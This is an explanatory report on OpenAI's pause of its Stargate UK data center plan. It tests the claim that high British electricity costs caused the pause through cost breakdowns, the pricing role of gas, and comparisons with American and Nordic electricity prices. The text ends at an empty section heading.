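# Energy costs as OpenAI's reason for pausing Stargate UK

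## What Stargate UK was and what OpenAI said when it paused

Stargate UK is a plan to run the models of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, on computers in Britain. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025 with Nvidia, the American chip designer, and Nscale, a British company that builds data centers and rents out the computers in them. On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the plan, saying that regulation and the cost of energy would have to improve before it went ahead. It soon became common to explain the pause by saying that British electricity was too expensive for AI.

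That explanation goes further than anything OpenAI said, and it implies a firmer project than the one OpenAI had agreed to. It is still easy to believe, because AI data centers use a lot of electricity.

### The September 2025 announcement

Stargate is OpenAI's program to expand data center capacity around the world, which began with a campus in Texas. The British branch had a narrower purpose than the wider program. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), it would strengthen Britain's "sovereign compute", meaning computing capacity inside a country for work that must stay under its jurisdiction. OpenAI's examples were critical public services, regulated industries like finance, research projects and national security partnerships. A bank whose rules keep customer data in Britain, for example, could then use OpenAI's models without sending it abroad.

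The partners expected to use several sites and named one, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle in North East England. It was to be part of a new AI Growth Zone, an area the government designates for large AI data centers and promises to help with planning, grid connection and electricity costs. The UK government's press release *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* ties Blyth, also in the North East, to a separate investment by Blackstone, an American investment firm, although some coverage lists Blyth as a second Stargate UK site. The £30 billion in the press release consists of £10 billion that Blackstone had committed at Blyth and £20 billion that future partners might bring. OpenAI never disclosed an investment figure for Stargate UK, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

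In its announcement, OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, "with the potential to scale to 31,000 GPUs over time". GPUs are the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. Offtake is a customer's agreement to rent capacity that another company builds and operates, so OpenAI committed only to exploring whether to rent the chips.

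Other parties made this sound firmer. NVIDIA (2025) wrote that the chips would be operating in Nscale's British data centers by 2026 and that it expected OpenAI to use them. The government said OpenAI would "take" up to 8,000. The press release from Nscale (2025) kept OpenAI's verb, "explore", but also advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. That total is the sum of 23,040 chips for a separate project with Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, 4,600 for an NVIDIA cloud service, and the full 31,000 that OpenAI had described only as a potential.

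Under the offtake arrangement, Nvidia would supply the chips, Nscale would house them, run them and pay for the power, and OpenAI would pay Nscale rent. Verdict describes the deal as leasing Nvidia's chips through Nscale, and reports that OpenAI did not go through with it. OpenAI would probably not have paid Cobalt Park's electricity bills directly, so British power prices would have affected it through Nscale's rent. In their announcements, the partners did not disclose what that rent would have been or how it would have changed with the price of power.

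A customer who is still exploring can also withdraw at little cost, and the owner of the capacity can look for another tenant. Something similar happened in Norway six days after the British pause. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional Nvidia chips from Nscale at a Narvik campus initially meant for OpenAI, which had been in talks for the capacity but never reached an agreement. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer of 21 April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), that Cobalt Park was also in discussions with "a number of alternative offtake customers".

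There was little physical work to stop when OpenAI paused Stargate UK. OpenAI was to explore its first 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, which ended nine days before the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) reported in July that nobody had lodged a planning application or begun construction at Cobalt Park.

### The statement of 9 April 2026

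Politico reported the pause first, and OpenAI then gave much the same statement to several news organizations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes an emailed version, in which OpenAI said it saw "huge potential for the UK's AI future" and called AI compute "foundational to that goal". The company said it was continuing to explore Stargate UK and would "move forward when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term infrastructure investment possible.

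Reuters reported the same condition in *OpenAI pauses UK data centre project over regulation, costs* (Muvija M and Sriram, 2026), which omits the remark about compute but includes OpenAI's remarks that London is home to its largest international research hub and that it supports the government's ambition to be a leader in AI. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* prints all of these sentences together as one statement. Bloomberg and Reuters therefore probably cut the same text in different places, rather than getting different explanations from OpenAI.

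OpenAI's statement to the American broadcaster CNBC had a different emphasis. In the passage quoted in Capacity's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation* (2026), the company said that "in the meantime" it would invest in talent, expand its local presence and keep the commitments in its agreement with the government on using AI in public services. The passage does not mention energy. When the Guardian asked in July whether anyone from OpenAI had visited the site, a spokesperson repeated the April statement, according to IT之家's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), a Chinese account of the Guardian's story.

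Every version comes back to one sentence, which uses the verb "explore", as in September. It introduces its conditions with "such as", so there may be others. Regulation comes first, but OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant. The Next Web took it to mean the unsettled British law on training AI with copyrighted material, while Quinn, in *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, wrote more broadly of legislation surrounding AI. The word could just as well cover planning rules.

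"The cost of energy" is equally vague. None of these versions gives a price that OpenAI faced in Britain, a price at which it would go ahead, a site where the problem arose, or a country it was using for comparison. Much of the coverage says that British industrial electricity costs about four times as much as American, but that figure comes from reporters, not OpenAI. In April The Next Web printed the ratio as its own background on energy costs, applying it to the United States, Finland, Norway and Sweden alike. By July the same outlet had put it in the sentence that says what OpenAI cited, where a hurried reader will take it for OpenAI's own claim. The remark that Britain has one of the highest energy costs in Europe also comes from a reporter, Bergen, in *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK data centre citing energy costs*, the fuller text of Bloomberg's story.

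OpenAI's complaint about energy costs may still be true, but it is hard to test because the company put no number on its condition for returning. If ministers cut the electricity price for data centers by a third, nobody could tell from the statement whether that was enough.

### What a price of electricity is

Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, usually measured in megawatts (MW) for data centers. Energy is the amount of electricity the machine uses over time, so drawing one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Developers give the size of a data center as the maximum power it can draw.

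The partners published no power figure for Stargate UK, but we can estimate it roughly from Nscale's plan for Loughton. Nscale intended to run 23,040 chips there on 50 MW, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Nvidia named the same generation of chip for Stargate UK. At that ratio, the first 8,000 GPUs would have needed about 17 MW, and all 31,000 about 67 MW. These estimates are crude, since Nscale may have planned for spare capacity at Loughton, but they are probably good enough to show the scale.

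A 17 MW data center running at full power uses 17 MWh every hour. Few run at full power all year, so estimating annual use requires a load factor, the average power drawn as a share of the maximum. If the load factor is 80 percent, an assumption made for this example, the data center uses about 119,000 MWh a year.

The cost of that electricity depends on the delivered price, which is the total a user pays for each unit. It consists of the wholesale price, at which generators sell to suppliers, plus network charges for the wires, policy costs (charges that pay for government schemes such as support for renewable generation) and taxes. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the wholesale price is £80 per MWh, network charges are £30, and policy costs and taxes add £40. The delivered price is then £150 per MWh, or 15p per kilowatt-hour, and the yearly bill is about £18 million. Each change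 of £10 per MWh, or 1p per kilowatt-hour, changes that bill by about £1.2 million.

In this example, the wholesale price is only a little over half of what the user pays, so comparing one country's wholesale price with another's delivered price gives a dramatic but meaningless ratio.

### The energy argument as five premises

OpenAI stated a condition for going ahead with Stargate UK. Many people take this to mean that it paused the project because British electricity costs too much, but that is right only if five things are true.

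1. Electricity costs a large user much more in Britain than in the places that compete with it for data centers.
2. The gap is large relative to the full cost of AI computing.
3. This particular project would have paid that high price.
4. OpenAI could do the work elsewhere, or put it off.
5. Cost decided the matter, and something else did not.

Most of the coverage argues only for the first premise and assumes the others, which do not follow from it. The Next Web, for example, goes straight from the fourfold price gap to the conclusion that the economics of a large British data center are "fundamentally different", without saying what share of the total cost electricity makes up. The total also includes chips, buildings and financing. A fourfold difference in a small cost can matter less than a ten percent difference in a large one, so the second premise needs its own evidence.

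The third premise is about one project, so national averages cannot establish it. Nscale would have bought the power under an unpublished contract, in a region where the government was planning a discount. The discount was still a plan when OpenAI paused the project. Parallel Parliament's *Electricity* (2026) reproduces an answer from 20 April in which the energy minister, Michael Shanks, spoke of a coming consultation.

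The fourth is hard to reconcile with the reason for having a Stargate UK. If the point was to serve customers whose work must stay in Britain, a cheaper data center in Texas or Norway is no substitute. OpenAI could still make those customers wait, or decide that there were too few of them to fill 8,000 chips and keep serving everyone else in Britain from abroad, as it already did for millions of British ChatGPT users. But lower electricity prices abroad explain less of the pause the more seriously one takes the word "sovereign".

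The fifth is the hardest to check because OpenAI has not published its deliberations. It can fail even if the other four hold, since a high energy price could justify the pause without being OpenAI's reason for it. Narayan told Parliament that neither energy pricing nor the regulatory environment had changed since the government announced the zone. By the end of April, the government was calling the pause part of a "wider recalibration" of Stargate worldwide, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2026).

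The five premises about the cost of power are often mixed with a separate claim about timing, that a new data center in Britain must wait too long for a connection to the electricity grid. OpenAI does not make this claim explicitly in its statement, although "regulation" and "such as" are loose enough to include it. The Next Web blurs the distinction by discussing the wait for connections under the heading of energy cost.

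The distinction matters because Cobalt Park may not have faced the usual delay. Stellium Datacenters' *Cobalt Park data centre campus has the power and connectivity* (2025) describes an existing data center there with a direct connection to the National Grid and "abundant power". Stellium is advertising its own building, however, and none of the Stargate partners said they would use it. At Loughton, by contrast, Microsoft dropped out in October 2026 over concerns about power supply, according to Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) notes that Reuters identified no motive, but it relays a separate report that Nscale could not expect enough power at the site until the 2030s. If that report is right, no discount on electricity would have let Loughton open in 2027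 as planned.

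## What large electricity users pay in Britain, and why

In the first quarter of 2026, British businesses that used between 70,000 and 150,000 MWh of electricity a year paid about £219 per MWh. The first 8,000 chips of Stargate UK would have needed a data center of roughly 17 MW, which falls into that group. The wholesale cost of electricity made up at most about half of the price these businesses paid. The war on Iran then pushed wholesale prices up sharply, so the reason for high British prices changed in the same year that OpenAI paused the project.

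### Which official price fits a data center

Published figures for British "industrial" electricity run from about 18p to about 25p per kilowatt-hour. They differ mainly because they cover different users.

The lowest figure is for manufacturers. Official statistics from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) put their average price at 18.5p in the first quarter of 2025 (*Quarterly Energy Prices*, 2025) and 17.47p a year later (*Quarterly Energy Prices*, 2026). Both figures exclude the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use. The government's *Industrial price methodology* weights each size of manufacturer by how much it buys, so heavy users have a large effect on the average. Some of the heaviest are steelworks and chemical plants that the government exempts from many of the charges on a normal bill. Steelmakers with that relief paid only £93 per MWh in 2025, according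 to a written answer by the minister Chris McDonald (*Iron and Steel*, 2026). A data center is not a manufacturer and does not qualify for the same relief, so 18.5p is too low an estimate of what it would pay.

A separate official series covers all non-domestic users, including shops, offices and data centers, and groups them by annual consumption. Catalyst Commercial's *Business Energy Cost Index* (2026) reproduces the prices for the first quarter of 2026, which include the Climate Change Levy. The last column below shows the size of data center that would fall in each band, assuming the same 80 percent load factor as before.

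| Official band | Annual use (MWh) | Price, early 2026 (p/kWh) | Data center size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2,000–19,999 | 25.00 | up to 3 MW |
| Large | 20,000–69,999 | 23.93 | 3–10 MW |
| Very large | 70,000–150,000 | 21.93 | 10–21 MW |
| Extra large | over 150,000 | about 21.4 (estimate) | over 21 MW |

The estimate in the bottom row assumes that the biggest users still pay slightly less than the band above them in the table. In early 2025, they paid 22.16p before the levy and the band above paid 22.49p, according to Small Business Prices' *Business electricity price index*.

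The 25p quoted for large users is rounded from 25.33p, which Turver's *High UK Electricity Prices Continue into 2025* took from the government's European comparison for the first half of 2025. The price for large users has since fallen to about 24p. The 24p sometimes quoted for medium users is closer to the average for all non-domestic users, which was 24.14p in early 2026; medium users paid 25p.

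A site of 15 to 70 MW belongs in the bottom two rows, so the right starting point is 21p to 22p, well above the manufacturing price and well below the price for "large" users. This is an average over contracts of different ages, since many businesses, as DESNZ points out, fix their price for a period and renegotiate at different times. A new data center would have no old contract keeping its price below or above current rates, so its price has to be estimated from the charges themselves.

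### The bill, line by line

The 17 MW site in the earlier example uses about 119,000 MWh a year. Here we assume that it connects directly to the national transmission grid, as the existing data center at Cobalt Park does.

The wholesale energy price was £70 to £75 per MWh in 2025–26, according to Utility Bidder's *UK business energy costs 2026*, a broker's guide that uses figures from the power company Drax. Users also pay for electricity that the grid loses as heat. Losses on the national grid add £1 to £2 per MWh. A small business at the end of the local network pays another £5 to £6 for losses there, which our site avoids.

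**Transmission charges** pay for the long-distance, high-voltage lines. Most of the charge is a fixed daily sum that depends on a site's size and connection. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs Britain's grid, gives the 2026–27 rates in *Final TNUoS Tariffs for 2026/27 Webinar* (2026). A transmission-connected site that uses between 64,451 and 163,880 MWh a year pays £7,586 a day, or £2.8 million a year, which is about £23 per MWh for our site.

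Above 163,880 MWh the daily charge rises to £20,829. A 24 MW data center would therefore pay about £45 per MWh, and a 67 MW one, big enough for all 31,000 chips, about £16. A 67 MW site connected to the local network at very high voltage would fall under a different set of bands and pay about £4 per MWh, plus local charges. So the transmission cost of a British data center depends on its size and its connection. Another charge, which varies by region and depends on use at the winter peak, adds about 30p per MWh at the national average rate.

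These charges are rising fast. The average fixed charge rose 63 percent in one year, from £15.72 to £25.68 per MWh. NESO expects the total it collects to grow from £7.6 billion in 2026–27 to £12.9 billion in 2030–31, as the grid companies build new lines.

**Distribution charges** pay for the local network. Utility Bidder puts them at £34 per MWh for a small business, but a site on the transmission grid pays no distribution charge. For a data center connected to the local network at very high voltage, the network company calculates a site-specific charge, usually far below the small-business rate. Standing charges on local networks will rise by 65 to 77 percent in April 2027, according to Energy Advice Hub's *A guide to non-commodity cost rises on your electricity bill*, which a consultancy published in July 2026.

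**Balancing charges** cover what NESO spends to keep supply equal to demand from second to second, including the constraint costs that arise when lines are full. Every user pays the same rate, £13.74 per MWh from April to September 2026. NESO had set £12.49 for the following six months but was considering an increase because its costs in early 2026 had exceeded its forecast. Generators used to pay part of this bill, but consumers have paid all of it since 2023, according to the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC).

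**Policy costs** consist of several levies that suppliers pass on. The biggest is the Renewables Obligation, which supports older wind farms and other renewable plants and costs about £33 per MWh in Utility Bidder's breakdown. Energy Advice Hub gives rates for most of the others:

- Contracts for Difference, which guarantee a price to newer low-carbon generators, cost about £10 in early 2026 and may reach £20.67 in the third quarter of 2027.
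- The Capacity Market, which pays power stations to be available when demand is high, was heading above £10 in the winter of 2025–26.
- Feed-in Tariffs, which support small-scale generation such as rooftop solar panels, cost £7 to £9.
- A levy for new nuclear plants, which began in November 2025, costs £3.49.

Two small levies add about another £1.50. Data centers pay one of them to help fund the relief that steelworks and other heavy industry receive.

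The Climate Change Levy has been £8.01 per MWh since April 2026. Operators of rented data centers can avoid most of it by signing an efficiency agreement with the government, but the full rate is the safer assumption for a new site.

The remaining component is the supplier's margin, which suppliers do not publish for large contracts, so the £3 below is a guess. The first column uses the 2025–26 wholesale price, and the second uses the price at the end of August 2026, after the war had driven it up.

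| Charge on a 17 MW site (£/MWh) | 2025–26 wholesale price | August 2026 wholesale price |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale energy | 72 | 130 |
| Transmission losses | 2 | 3 |
| Transmission charges | 23 | 23 |
| Distribution charges | 0 | 0 |
| Balancing charges | 14 | 14 |
| Renewables Obligation | 33 | 33 |
| Contracts for Difference | 10 | 10 |
| Capacity Market | 10 | 10 |
| Feed-in Tariffs | 8 | 8 |
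| Nuclear and smaller levies | 5 | 5 |
| Climate Change Levy | 8 | 8 |
| Supplier's margin | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **188** | **247** |

At £188 the site's yearly bill is about £22 million, and at £247 it is about £29 million.

The lower total is about £30 below the official average for very large users. Most of that gap is probably because the average includes older contracts, signed when wholesale power cost more, and sites that pay for a local network. The split between the lines agrees fairly well with industry figures. Costs other than wholesale energy make up about 60 percent of the first column, and Energy Advice Hub says they typically make up 60 to 65 percent of a bill.

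The policy lines are the least certain. They total £74 including the Climate Change Levy, whereas the Department for Business and Trade's *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme* (2025) puts policy costs for very large industrial users at about £61, or 27 percent of the bill. Some of the difference is because the charges have risen. TEC's *Quarterly Non Commodity Update Q425* (2025), from a consortium that buys energy for universities, gives an illustrative breakdown for 2025–26. If we scale its percentages from the known rate of the Climate Change Levy, the same charges come to about £63. Since then, the nuclear levy has been introduced and the Capacity Market and Contracts for Difference charges have increased.

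But the Department also expects businesses to save only £35 to £40 when it exempts them from the Renewables Obligation, Feed-in Tariffs and the Capacity Market in 2027. Those three charges add up to £51 in the table. Support for the oldest Renewables Obligation projects starts to expire that year, which may explain part of the gap. The Capacity Market figure is also likely to be too high for a data center, because suppliers recover that cost from electricity used on winter evenings, and a data center uses about the same amount at all hours. The policy total could be £10 too high.

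### How gas sets the wholesale price

Buyers of wholesale electricity take the cheapest offers from generators first. The offer from the most expensive power station that Britain needs at a given moment sets the price for everyone.

Suppose that Britain needs 30,000 MWh in a certain hour, with these (invented) offers:

- wind and solar farms: 16,000 MWh at £5
- nuclear plants: 5,000 MWh at £10
- efficient gas plants: 6,000 MWh at £110
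- older gas plants: 6,000 MWh at £130

Wind, solar and nuclear supply 21,000 MWh, and the efficient gas plants bring the total to 27,000. The last 3,000 must come from the older gas plants, so every generator receives £130 per MWh, including the wind farms that would have accepted £5. Buyers pay £3.9 million for the hour. If each generator received only its own offer, buyers would pay about £1.2 million, although generators would soon raise their offers.

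If wind output rises by 4,000 MWh, the older gas plants are no longer needed and the price falls, but only to £110, because the efficient gas plants are still running. Wind has to supply 9,000 MWh more before gas stops setting the price. A country can therefore build many wind farms and see little change in its wholesale price for years.

Gas plants produce 30 percent of the electricity in this example, close to the real share. DESNZ's *Energy Trends and Prices statistical release* (2026), published in July, puts gas at 29.4 percent of the output of Britain's major power producers and renewables at 53.1 percent.

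Gas set the British electricity price 97 percent of the time in 2021, compared with 36 percent in the European Union, according to Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity*. The 97 percent figure is the one usually cited, but gas plants now make less than the 43 percent of British electricity they made in 2021. The share of hours in which they set the price has probably fallen too, though by less than their output. Cran-McGreehin's *International energy prices* says only that gas sets the price "the vast majority of the time", which is safer wording for 2026.

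Market prices are consistent with gas plants setting the price of electricity. At the end of August 2026, gas cost 167p per therm and electricity for next-day delivery cost £130 per MWh, according to *Business energy market update* (Gunn, 2026). A therm is 29.3 kilowatt-hours, so gas cost £57 per MWh of heat. A plant that turns half of that heat into electricity burns two units of gas for each unit of power, so its fuel cost £114 per MWh of electricity. Adding the cost of its carbon emissions brings the total very close to the market price. By the same arithmetic, each rise of 10p per therm adds about £7 to the cost of a MWh of electricity.

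When the market price is high, wind farms with a Contract for Difference pay back whatever they earn above their guaranteed price, which reduces suppliers' levy payments. The £10 line in the table should therefore fall when gas is expensive, which would make the August total slightly too high. Generators under the older Renewables Obligation keep the market price and receive their subsidy on top.

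### What the war on Iran did to prices

British energy prices were falling before the war. In the first quarter of 2026, the average non-domestic price was 6.2 percent lower than a year earlier for electricity and 6.7 percent lower for gas. DESNZ dates the war's effect on crude oil to March, and by May oil cost 68 percent more than in February. The war affected gas and electricity bills more slowly because so many customers had fixed their prices, so the official averages up to March show almost none of its effect.

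In September 2025, the steelmakers' trade association, UK Steel, forecast that its members would pay £59.48 per MWh for electricity in 2025–26, according to SteelOrbis' *UK Steel warns power prices remain uncompetitive, calls for contracts for difference* (2025). In April 2026 it put the price at about £84, according to Steel Times International's *UK steel electricity scheme welcome but more to be done for steelmakers*. Neither figure shows what a data center would pay, and neither matches the government's figure of £93 for steelmakers in 2025. The increase of about £25 is more useful. Steelmakers avoid most other charges, so the increase should be mostly wholesale cost, which our 17 MW site would also have to pay. It would add about £3 million to the site's yearly bill.

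Prices then climbed further. In May, British wholesale electricity was more than 30 percent above the European Union's median, according to PwC's *Powered up or priced out* (2026). Next-day power reached £146 per MWh in mid-August, then eased to £130 at the end of the month, about 80 percent above the 2025–26 level. Household bills rose in July, when the regulator's cap on a typical yearly energy bill went up 13 percent, from £1,641 to £1,862, according to Ofgem's *Summary of changes to energy price cap 1 July to 30 September* (2026). Ofgem's *Changes to energy price cap between 1 October and 31 December 2026* (2026), which announced the October cap, described wholesale gas prices as "still high due to global events".

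According to UK Steel's figures, the market price changed a good deal between September and April, although Narayan told Parliament that energy pricing had not changed. This gives some support to OpenAI's complaint about energy, but the £130 and £146 prices came months after the pause and cannot have caused it.

A data center that opened in 2027 would have bought some of its power in advance, so its costs would have depended partly on how long traders expected the high prices of 2026 to last, and not on 2026 spot prices. In August, traders were raising the price of contracts for delivery as late as 2028, though Gunn found the largest increases in contracts for the nearest months.

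### Gas or government policy?

People who agree on these prices still disagree bitterly about their cause. If the cause is gas, British power should become cheaper as renewables replace it, but if it is the cost of supporting renewables, building more of them could raise prices further.

Simon Cran-McGreehin is head of analysis at the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a think tank that favors the move to renewables. He argues that British electricity prices are high because they follow gas prices, which international markets set. He quotes the head of Energy UK, which represents energy companies, calling it "crystal clear" that wholesale costs have driven bills up. He also quotes UK Steel, which names wholesale electricity as the main reason its members pay more than European rivals. Academic work by UKERC likewise attributes 66 percent of the growth in household bills since 2021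 to wholesale fuel costs.

*Energy bills latest*, from Net Zero Watch, a group that campaigns against Britain's net zero policy, takes the other side, as does David Turver, who writes a newsletter with similar views. Their best argument is that Britain has some of the highest industrial electricity prices in the world but middling gas prices, so gas cannot explain why its electricity is unusually expensive. Turver adds that the country spends about £12 billion a year on renewable subsidies and over £4 billion on balancing and backup.

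Their facts about gas are right. In DESNZ's comparison of Britain and 14 European Union countries for the second half of 2025, British businesses paid the highest price for electricity and slightly less than the median for gas. But their conclusion does not follow, because Britain could pay the same as France for gas and still have much more expensive wholesale power. The price of electricity depends on how often gas plants set it, as well as on what gas costs. Deloitte found that gas set the price only 7 percent of the time in France, which has many nuclear plants.

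Turver's historical argument is harder to rebut. British industrial electricity was cheaper than German in 2008, but by 2020 it cost well above both German and French prices. The Department for Business and Trade likewise estimates that British electricity prices rose by about half over that period. The gas crisis cannot have caused these changes, because gas prices did not surge until 2021.

Net Zero Watch also accuses DESNZ of hiding policy costs under the heading of wholesale prices. The accusation has some merit, at least for household bills. The breakdown that UKERC uses, which follows the regulator's price cap, does not count Contracts for Difference or the Capacity Market as policy costs. Net Zero Watch's *Why electricity prices will keep rising* reclassifies Contracts for Difference as a policy cost. But the accusation goes too far when it includes the Renewables Obligation and Feed-in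 Tariffs, which UKERC does count as policy costs, and new power lines, which it counts as network costs. The table above lists all of these separately from wholesale energy, so the dispute does not affect it.

UK Steel's evidence has a different weakness. Its members are already free of most policy and network charges, so wholesale energy makes up nearly all of their bills and is naturally the main cause of the gap they see. The same explanation should not be applied to a data center that pays every charge in full.

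Deloitte's claim that gas "dwarfed" the effect of green policies also calls for caution. Deloitte puts the Renewables Obligation, Feed-in Tariffs and the Climate Change Levy at about 10 percent of industrial bills, but they make up 26 percent (£49 out of £188) on our 17 MW site at the 2025–26 wholesale price. Deloitte may be averaging over users with exemptions.

At the 2025–26 wholesale price, energy and losses cost £74 per MWh, policy costs and the Climate Change Levy together add another £74, and transmission and balancing add £37. Neither side's explanation therefore accounts for the whole bill. Net Zero Watch would count most of the £37 as policy costs, because it blames renewables for the growth in network and balancing costs. That would raise the policy share to almost 60 percent, but this is an upper limit, since Britain would need power lines and a balanced grid even if every plant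 burned gas. The war has also raised balancing costs, because NESO pays more for some of its interventions when energy prices are volatile. The extra wind power that subsidies support lowers the wholesale part of the bill by pushing the most expensive gas plants out of the market, as in the example above, but bills don't show this saving.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two comparisons. Britain pays more than it used to mainly because of gas, at least since 2021. Before the war, however, it differed from its neighbors mainly in its policy costs. In November 2025, the Department for Business and Trade described British wholesale prices as broadly comparable to those of similar nations other than the United States, but put policy costs for very large users at £61 per MWh, against about £2 in France and £10 in Germany. OpenAI's complaint compares Britain with other places, so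 policy costs explained it better than gas did until the spring of 2026.

The war then strengthened the argument that gas is to blame for high electricity prices. At the end of August, energy and losses made up 54 percent of our site's bill and policy costs 30 percent. If the gas price returned to its earlier level, the site would still pay about £188 per MWh. If gas stayed expensive but the government removed every policy cost and the Climate Change Levy, the site would pay about £173 per MWh.

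## How British electricity prices compare with American and Nordic ones

A large data center in Britain pays roughly three to four times the American average for its electricity. British businesses pay about three times as much as Finnish ones and about two and a half times as much as Swedish ones. Large users therefore do pay much more in Britain than in competing countries, which is the first premise of the energy argument. The "four times" figure common in coverage of Stargate UK is near the top of the range for the United States and too high for Sweden. That figure came from an official table that no longer includes an American price.

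### Where "four times" comes from

In an article on energy-intensive industries, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that British industrial users paid the highest electricity price in 2023 among the 24 countries that had reported to the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly rich countries. The British price was 46 percent above the median, almost 50 percent higher than in France and Germany, and four times as high as in the United States and Canada. The ONS took the figures from DESNZ's *International non-domestic energy prices* tables, which convert the prices governments report to the IEA into pence at the year's average exchange rate. The prices include taxes, minus any that users get back.

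At the time, the table listed the British price for 2023 as 25.85p per kilowatt-hour. A quarter of that is about 6.5p, or 8 cents at that year's exchange rate. The State of Nebraska's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, which reproduces data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives an average industrial price of 8.13 cents for 2024. The claim's arithmetic was therefore sound, and the American price it implied was believable.

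In its September 2025 release, DESNZ lists the United States, Norway and Australia as countries that provided no industrial price for 2024. Turver reports in *UK Industrial Electricity Prices Still Highest* that the revised table leaves the American column blank from 2021 onward, and that DESNZ also raised the British price for 2023 to 27.15p. The official "four times" figure comes from an edition that DESNZ has since replaced.

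We can still make the comparison for 2024 by taking the American price from the EIA. Turver gives the British price in the new table as 26.63p per kWh, or £266 per MWh. The American average of 8.13 cents per kWh is about £64 per MWh at $1.28 to the pound, so the British price was 4.2 times the American one. Canada, which did report, had the lowest price in the table at 7.43p per kWh, and the British price was 3.6 times that.

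This ratio compares different kinds of customer. The British price is for a medium-sized user, according to DESNZ's notes on its international comparisons, while the American price is an average over all industrial customers, including very heavy users on low rates. The closest British equivalent to that average is probably the manufacturing price, which was about 17.8p in the second quarter of 2024, or only 2.8 times the American price. This second ratio is fairer for industry as a whole but a poor one for a data center, which doesn't get the relief that lowers the manufacturing average.

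Full Fact's *Does the UK have the ‘most expensive’ electricity in the world?* (2025) notes that the official comparisons cover only IEA and European Union members, so they cannot show that Britain has the most expensive electricity in the world. Full Fact also warns against comparing prices across the two sets of figures, which use different exchange rates.

### The Social Market Foundation's estimate

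Robinson and Asthana Gibson (2025) gave the same number in *How to power AI*, a report for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. They wrote that British electricity prices were four times American ones and 46 percent above the IEA median, and that European competitors could supply greener electricity "at substantially lower prices". The House of Commons Library, which briefs members of Parliament, restated this as a finding about the cost of powering a data center. In the Library's *Data centres*, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2025) wrote that the foundation had found this cost to be higher in Britain than in other European markets and four times higher than in the United States. The edition of 23 November 2026, by Clark and colleagues, has the same wording.

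Both of the foundation's ratios match those ONS took from the 2023 table, so Robinson and Asthana Gibson probably started from the IEA's national prices rather than collecting quotes for data centers. They say the median covers 31 countries, although only 24 had reported when ONS used the table.

Their report also gives an example of a small 5 MW data center that uses 43,800 MWh a year, running at full power all year. At 2023 prices, its yearly electricity bill would be about £11.3 million in Britain, £7.8 million at the IEA median and £2.8 million in the United States. The bills differ by the same ratio as the prices, whatever the size of the data center, so the estimate repeats the IEA comparison and should not count as separate evidence for it. It also can't show whether data centers pay the national average price, which is what we need to know.

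### Prices in seven places

A better comparison would match users of similar size. For the United States, the closest match is Brubaker & Associates' *October 2025 Survey of Electricity Cost for an Industrial Customer* (2025). The consultancy used public rates to calculate what a customer drawing 50 MW from the transmission grid at a load factor of 90 percent would pay at about 30 American utilities. A data center fits that description well. The average was $67.70 per MWh.

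Based on the line-by-line estimate in the previous section, the same customer would pay a delivered price of about £184 per MWh in Britain at the 2025–26 wholesale price. It would use about 394,000 MWh a year, so its fixed transmission charge would be about £19 per MWh instead of the £23 that a 17 MW site pays. The other charges are unchanged.

The most recent Nordic prices come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU electricity prices for businesses drop, but Nordic nations see sharp rises* (2026). They are for businesses that use only 500 to 2,000 MWh a year, so the table compares them with the British price for medium users, the nearest band in the earlier table.

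| Place and type of user | Period | Price (£/MWh) | Closest British price (£/MWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, average industrial | 2024 | 64 | 266 | 4.2 |
| US, 50 MW user | October 2025 | 51 | 184 | 3.6 |
| Texas, average industrial | December 2025 | 51 | 219 | 4.3 |
| Texas, 50 MW user of Entergy Texas | October 2025 | 38 | 184 | 4.9 |
| Virginia, average commercial | 2024 | 68 | 266 | 3.9 |
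| Norway | 2024 | none reported to the IEA | 266 | – |
| Sweden, small business user | January–June 2026 | 104 | 250 | 2.4 |
| Finland, small business user | January–June 2026 | 78 | 250 | 3.2 |

The conversions use round exchange rates of $1.28 to the pound for 2024, $1.32 for late 2025 and €1.15 for 2026. All prices exclude sales tax or VAT, the latter of which most businesses in Europe can reclaim. The British prices include the Climate Change Levy, and Eurostat's usual series for businesses includes energy taxes that businesses cannot recover.

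The average industrial price for Texas comes from YCharts' *Texas Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price*, which republishes EIA data. The table gives a commercial price for Virginia because the EIA counts data centers as commercial users, along with shops and offices. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they raise its average commercial use. In the State of Nebraska's companion table for commercial users, the average Virginian customer used 14,715 kWh a month in 2024, compared with 5,495 in North Carolina and 4,202 in West Virginia. Virginia also had the lowest price of the three, at 8.72 cents. Texan commercial users paid 8.55 cents, so the ratio for Texas in 2024 was about 4.0 if we treat a data center as commercial.

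The Next Web's fourfold ratio was nearly right for Finland before 2026. Finnish prices rose by more than 18 percent in the year to the first half of 2026, so they were probably about £64 per MWh a year earlier, when large British users paid £253. Sweden's price also rose by more than 18 percent, but the British price was only about three times as high even before that increase.

### Why American electricity is cheap

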